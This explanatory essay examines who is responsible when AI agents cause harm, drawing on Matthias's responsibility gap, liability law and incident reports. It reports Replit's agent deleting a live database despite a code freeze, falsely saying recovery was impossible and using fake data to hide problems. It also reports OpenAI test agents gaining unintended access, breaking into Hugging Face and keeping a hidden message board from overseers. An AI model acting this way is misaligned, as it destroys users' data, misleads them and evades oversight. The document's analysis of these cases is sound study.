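The refund shop will face the same choice when a customer's dot asks for her money back. If the dot borrows her login, the shop can't tell that an agent is present, so it can't decide whether to accept it. If the dot has its own identity and a token from the customer, the shop can see what she has allowed it to do and apply its own rules as well. Booth and colleagues plan to begin the NIST project with agents inside organisations and leave cases like this one, which involve outside agents from untrusted sources, for later.

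## Responsibility for what agents do

Suppose a customer's agent asks a shop for a refund she isn't entitled to, and the shop's agent pays it. Both agents may have stayed within their permissions, but the shop has lost $40 and wants to know who is responsible. The answer can differ depending on whether the shop means causal, moral or legal responsibility.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought a harm about. A storm can be causally responsible for a flood, although nobody blames it. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or owes an explanation. Legal responsibility concerns who has to pay compensation or face a penalty, and can fall on people who did nothing wrong.

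In the Lopez case, the causes of the mistaken refund include the agent's vague question, the customer's "yes" and a refund tool that didn't check whose order it was. The customer answered honestly, so she isn't to blame. The engineer who designed the tool may be, if the risk was obvious. The shop owes the customer her $40 whoever is to blame.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody deserves blame. With an ordinary machine, whoever has control over the outcome is responsible for it. The maker's manual describes what the machine will do, and people who use it as described accept responsibility for the results. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Ordinary software fits this pattern because a programmer wrote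 every statement and can find and fix the errors.

Machines that learn in use don't fit the usual way of assigning responsibility. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the building's traffic and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a valuable meeting. The maker can reply that it could neither predict nor prevent the delay, because the lifts had changed their own settings since the sale.

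The argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could control and foresee it.
2. Nobody specified or could foresee this particular action.
3. The machine isn't something anyone can sensibly blame.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap". His examples mostly involve machines that keep adjusting their own parameters, which the refund agent's model doesn't do. But the argument applies to the agent, because nobody wrote its response to an empty lookup.

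### Control and foresight

Blame most plausibly depends on how much control a person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias as arguing that the less people can control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Matthias imagines a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody would blame the technician.

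However, people can control an outcome without controlling every decision that leads to it. The lift company could have added a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. The rule would have brought the executive a lift regardless of what the lifts had learned, just as a $50 limit holds regardless of what the refund agent's model outputs.

Legal responsibility depends even less on control of the particular act. Employers pay for many employee mistakes that they did not foresee, and a victim may get compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion look broader than it is.

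An agent's operator can often foresee what kinds of harm it will cause, even without being able to foresee the particular actions that will cause them. If a refund agent pays the wrong person in 1% of cases, a shop with 10,000 requests a month can't know which customers will be affected, but it can be sure that some will. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month without a wrong payment is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

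Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out errors. But people can be to blame for taking a risk without knowing whom it will harm. A driver who speeds past a school, for example, doesn't know which child might step into the road. Matthias also says that errors are unavoidable in machines that learn by trial and error, so their makers can foresee that some will occur.

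A developer shouldn't be to blame for everything an agent does just because anyone can foresee that it "might do something harmful". A reasonable test is whether the foreseeable harm was specific enough for the developer to identify a precaution. For example, a developer who foresees that the agent may refund the wrong customer can add a check that matches customers to orders, but one who foresees only that it may cause harm somehow has no precaution to take except not using it.

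More harms meet this test as companies report incidents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all within about two weeks in July and August, that their models had gained access to other organisations' systems. In several of the recent cases, a model used access that nobody meant to give it, such as an internet connection. A developer who now leaves an agent connected to the internet during testing can't plausibly say that a break-in was unforeseeable.

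### Delegated discretion

The strongest premise is that nobody can sensibly blame the machine. Researchers disagree about whether agents have mental states, but blaming an agent would achieve little even if it does. The refund agent has no money to repay a customer. Its developer can retrain the model and the shop can delete a faulty note, but these are repairs that people have to make.

Someone can still be to blame for what an agent does, because someone chose to use it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes delegating an action from delegating discretion, which is the judgement about how to do the task. A driver delegates an action to an airbag. A shop that tells an agent to "resolve this request" also lets it decide whether to search by name or ask for an order number. The shop didn't make that decision, but it chose to delegate it, and it chose the agent's tools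 and limits.

*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) applies this to the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Each agent had considerable freedom in how it pursued its task. Weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's security staff had noticed agents using a shared software service as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed the tests. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board, and the agents set up another.

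OpenAI had a warning that the agents were sharing discoveries between runs that were meant to be separate, though it may not have foreseen the route they took into Hugging Face. Singh argues that builders and deployers remain responsible for keeping agents within limits even when an agent does something unexpected. The case also shows how an organisation can be responsible when no single employee knew enough to deserve much blame. The researchers, security staff and engineers each had part of the evidence, and it was OpenAI's job to combine it.

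Some of the gap remains. Another of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. A false alarm does real harm to the patient, but perhaps nobody deserves blame for it if the designers chose sensibly and told everyone about the system's limits. The same can happen when a careful doctor makes a wrong diagnosis. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and they could do the same here.

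### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can also appear to close the gap by blaming a person who was close to the failure but had little control over the automated system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone". The person takes the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

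Passi and Singh use Elish's term for people who supervise agents. They quote OpenAI telling users "you're always in control" in its 2025 announcement of an agent in ChatGPT. In their view, to supervise an agent effectively, people must understand what it can do, see what it is doing well enough to know when to pause it, have real control over it and be able to step in before the damage is done.

Suppose a member of the shop's staff has to approve 300 refunds a day, with 20 seconds for each. She approves the Lopez refund because the request doesn't show the mistake, and the shop's log records her as the approver. But the shop decided what she would see and how long she would have. She would deserve more of the blame if the request had shown that the order belonged to a different address, and she had had time to check and the authority to refuse.

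Programmers face the same difficulty with code. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and asked whether a developer who approves a very large change written by an agent has meaningful control over it. They advise teams to keep changes small enough to review and to record who approved them. The two recommendations belong together, because if a change is too large to review carefully, a record of who approved it mainly identifies someone to blame.

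### The deletion of a live database

A widely reported case from July 2025 shows that how a failure is described affects who seems responsible for it. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the code.

According to SaaStr's *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Replit's agent deleted the app's live database after nine days of work. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and had given 11 warnings in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands after some database queries returned empty results. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but *An AI-powered coding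 tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

Most of the details come from Lemkin and from the agent's own replies. The agent attributed its actions partly to panic, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Reports also differ on what the agent's fake data was meant to hide. Huang (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the agent invented 4,000 user records to hide the deletion, whereas NDTV reports Lemkin's complaint that it used fake data to cover up bugs.

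Each row of the table describes the same deletion.

| Description | What went wrong | Remedy | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | The model responded to empty results with destructive commands | Better training or a different model | The model's developer, and Replit for choosing the model |
| Software bug | The harness carried out the commands during a freeze | Code that refuses them | Replit |
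| Pipeline fault | Development work and the live app shared one database | Two databases, with a fixed step for publishing changes | Replit, and possibly SaaStr for not checking |
| Agent's action | The agent took a step that its user had forbidden | Less authority, and checks on what it reports | Replit for the agent's powers, and Lemkin for what he delegated |

Calling the deletion a model error is accurate, but a better model would be only a partial remedy. It would make such mistakes less often but would still have access to the live data. "Model error" better describes the false claim about recovery. SaaStr says the agent couldn't read Replit's documentation on restoring data, and Replit has since given it access.

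The problem was the design of Replit's harness. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr writes that enforcing a true one was "simply impossible" in Replit's system. Fixing this meant adding a feature Replit had never built. "Software bug" isn't quite the right term, because a bug is normally code doing something its makers didn't intend, and the harness worked as designed.

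Describing the system as a pipeline suggests the most reliable remedy, which is to separate the development and production databases. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that this separation would be automatic. Replit's *Create production database when publishing* explains that a published app now uses its own database, so later development work doesn't directly change live data. This protection doesn't depend on what the model outputs.

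Whether Replit was careless not to do this earlier depends on the cost and the risk. A well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand treats someone as careless if they skip a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose one project in 10,000 would lose its live data each year, at a cost of $20,000. The expected loss is $2 per project per year, so Replit should separate the databases if this costs less than $2. The figures are invented, but the calculation doesn't require Replit to foresee which project the agent would damage or what command it would use. SaaStr asks whether the shared database was its own fault, and answers that it never imagined the two would be the same.

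Only describing the database deletion as an agent's action explains why the same software had worked on the project for days beforehand. The model chose the deletion after receiving the empty results. No line of code ordered it at that point, so searching for a faulty line wouldn't have found the cause. This description also covers harm that separate databases can't prevent, such as an agent ruining the development copy or giving its user false information.

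Huang argues that the harm in the Replit case came from many steps that were each plausible, and that checks on single operations can't catch such harm. The argument fits the Lopez refund better. For Replit, one check that blocked the deletion of live data would have been enough.

Lemkin's share of the responsibility seems small. He didn't know about the shared database and couldn't enforce the freeze, so he lacked two of the conditions that Passi and Singh consider necessary for supervision. He did rely on the agent's claim that the data was gone, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described how to restore it. Lemkin told Nolan that he would now challenge such a claim. His mistake could only have delayed the recovery, because he made it after the deletion.

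The agent wrote that the deletion was "a catastrophic failure on my part". This resembles accepting responsibility, but it did not compensate anyone. Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation.

### What the law says so far

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims decision by a tribunal in British Columbia, has become a standard reference on companies' responsibility for AI, although it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, but staff later told him that Air Canada didn't allow this.

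Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that Rivers found for Moffatt and awarded him C$650.88 in damages because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The law firm Lerners lists what Moffatt had to establish: the airline owed him a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, the airline was negligent in making it, he relied on it, and he lost money as a result. He did not have to show that Air Canada had foreseen the chatbot's particular statement.

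The description of Air Canada's chatbot as a separate legal entity comes from Rivers, though people often attribute it to the airline. Rivers wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting this, and called it "a remarkable submission". The decision is limited as a precedent, and the law academic Steve Hedley described it at the time as low-level and rather superficial in its analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

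California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, people who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state enacted this rule as AB 316 in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

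The rule is narrow. Its final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, although TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. If someone sued the refund shop in California, the shop couldn't argue that the agent had acted by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of mistake or that the agent's developer was partly to blame. AB 316 therefore still allows disputes about foresight like the one Matthias's argument raises.

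It may also change few results in the near future. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had won with the autonomy defence. The law applies to models as well as agents, since it covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. That includes the refund shop's email labeller and its agent, but probably not its handwritten refund program.

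The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, while the older rules continue to cover earlier ones. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective, so a manufacturer may be liable for harm that results from what the product learns after the sale.

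The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. A family that lost its photographs to a defective agent could have a claim, but a business in SaaStr's position, or a customer waiting for $40, would have to rely on a contract or other law.

Singapore has issued voluntary guidance instead of a liability rule. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) report that it released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on January 22, 2026, and that they know of no other formal framework specifically for agentic AI. The framework describes agentic AI as systems that plan over several steps to reach set objectives, and states that there is no consensus on what an agent is. According to Huang, it recommends that organisations assess risks in advance, limit permissions,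 make people accountable, and test and monitor their agents. A court could still treat such guidance as evidence of what a careful company does.

### Product, tool or employee

Lawyers and philosophers usually fit agents into existing categories. Treating an agent as a tool makes its user responsible. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses takes this view in defending the principle that people are responsible for the harm they cause, however autonomous their tools are. The Ninth Circuit also called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool, but only for the purposes of two anti-hacking laws.

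Treating an agent as its user's tool requires no new legal ideas, and it prevents people from avoiding responsibility by acting through an agent. If a customer tells her dot to claim a refund for a kettle that isn't broken, she is as responsible as if she had written the email herself. But someone using an agent leaves decisions to it, whereas someone using a hammer directs every blow. Holding Lemkin responsible for the deletion because he was using Replit's agent would put him in the moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for something they had little control over.

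Treating the agent as a product shifts responsibility to its developer, who can correct a bad design for every customer at once. It also spares a victim from having to find out which engineer was careless. But it can be hard to decide what counts as a defect. A candle that explodes once in 1,000 uses is defective, but it is less clear whether an agent is defective if it mishandles one unusual request in 1,000 and a human clerk would do no better. The shop has also changed the product by adding its own instructions, tools and notes. If the agent waives the requirement for photographs because of a note it saved at the shop, the developer can reasonably argue that it sold a different product.

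The comparison with an employee fits delegated discretion best. Under vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*, employers generally have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. A 2020 article by Lior, included in Raji and Bashir's review, applies the doctrine to AI. This helps a customer because the shop answers for the agent's mistakes just as it would for a clerk's, and she doesn't need to know how the agent works.

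But the doctrine normally starts from a wrong by the employee. Courts judge that wrong by what a reasonable person would have done, and they have no settled standard for a reasonable agent. An employee can also refuse an improper order, and may fear losing a job or being sued, while an agent has no wages or property at stake. The most awkward problem is that an employer may escape liability if the employee acted outside the job. Replit's agent broke an explicit instruction, so a company in a similar case might argue that its agent had acted outside its assigned task. That would restore much of the defence that California has just abolished.

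These approaches can coexist because they suit different relationships. The employee rule works well between the shop and its customers if courts drop the exception for acts outside the job. Product liability and contract terms are more useful between the shop and the company that sold it the agent. The tool comparison fits best when someone deliberately uses an agent to do something wrong.

### Duties of developers, deployers and users

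Each party should be responsible for roughly what it can change. Passi and Singh assign most duties to builders and deployers, and warn against making users responsible for systems that weren't designed to be supervised. The table applies this to the refund agent, where the customer is the user.

| | What they control | Duties in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, the harness and the tools on offer | Supply a refund tool that can check who owns an order; test the agent and disclose its known failures; make its traces usable |
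| Deployer | The task, permissions, instructions and staff | Turn the check on; set limits; give staff time and authority to refuse; compensate customers |
| User | What they ask for and tell the agent | Answer honestly; correct mistakes they notice |

One company can hold two of these roles. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both built the models and ran the tests, so it had no separate deployer to share the duties with. A user who sets an agent's permissions, as many programmers do, takes on part of the deployer's role and more of the responsibility.

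Passi and Singh recommend that deployers adopt an agent only if they are guaranteed access to incident records and the right to an independent review. Deployers should also decide in advance who can stop the agent, withdraw its access or demand a rerun, and count this work as part of those people's jobs. If a deployer waits until a customer complains, its supplier may have deleted the records or may have no obligation to share them.

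A contract between the shop and its supplier can divide the cost of mistakes, but the customer shouldn't have to wait while the two companies argue. In the Lopez case, the shop should pay the first Maria Lopez straight away and ask the second to return the $40. If the supplier had promised that its refund tool would match customers to orders, the shop could claim its losses from the supplier. If the tool had offered that check and the shop had turned it off to save staff time, the shop should bear the losses itself.
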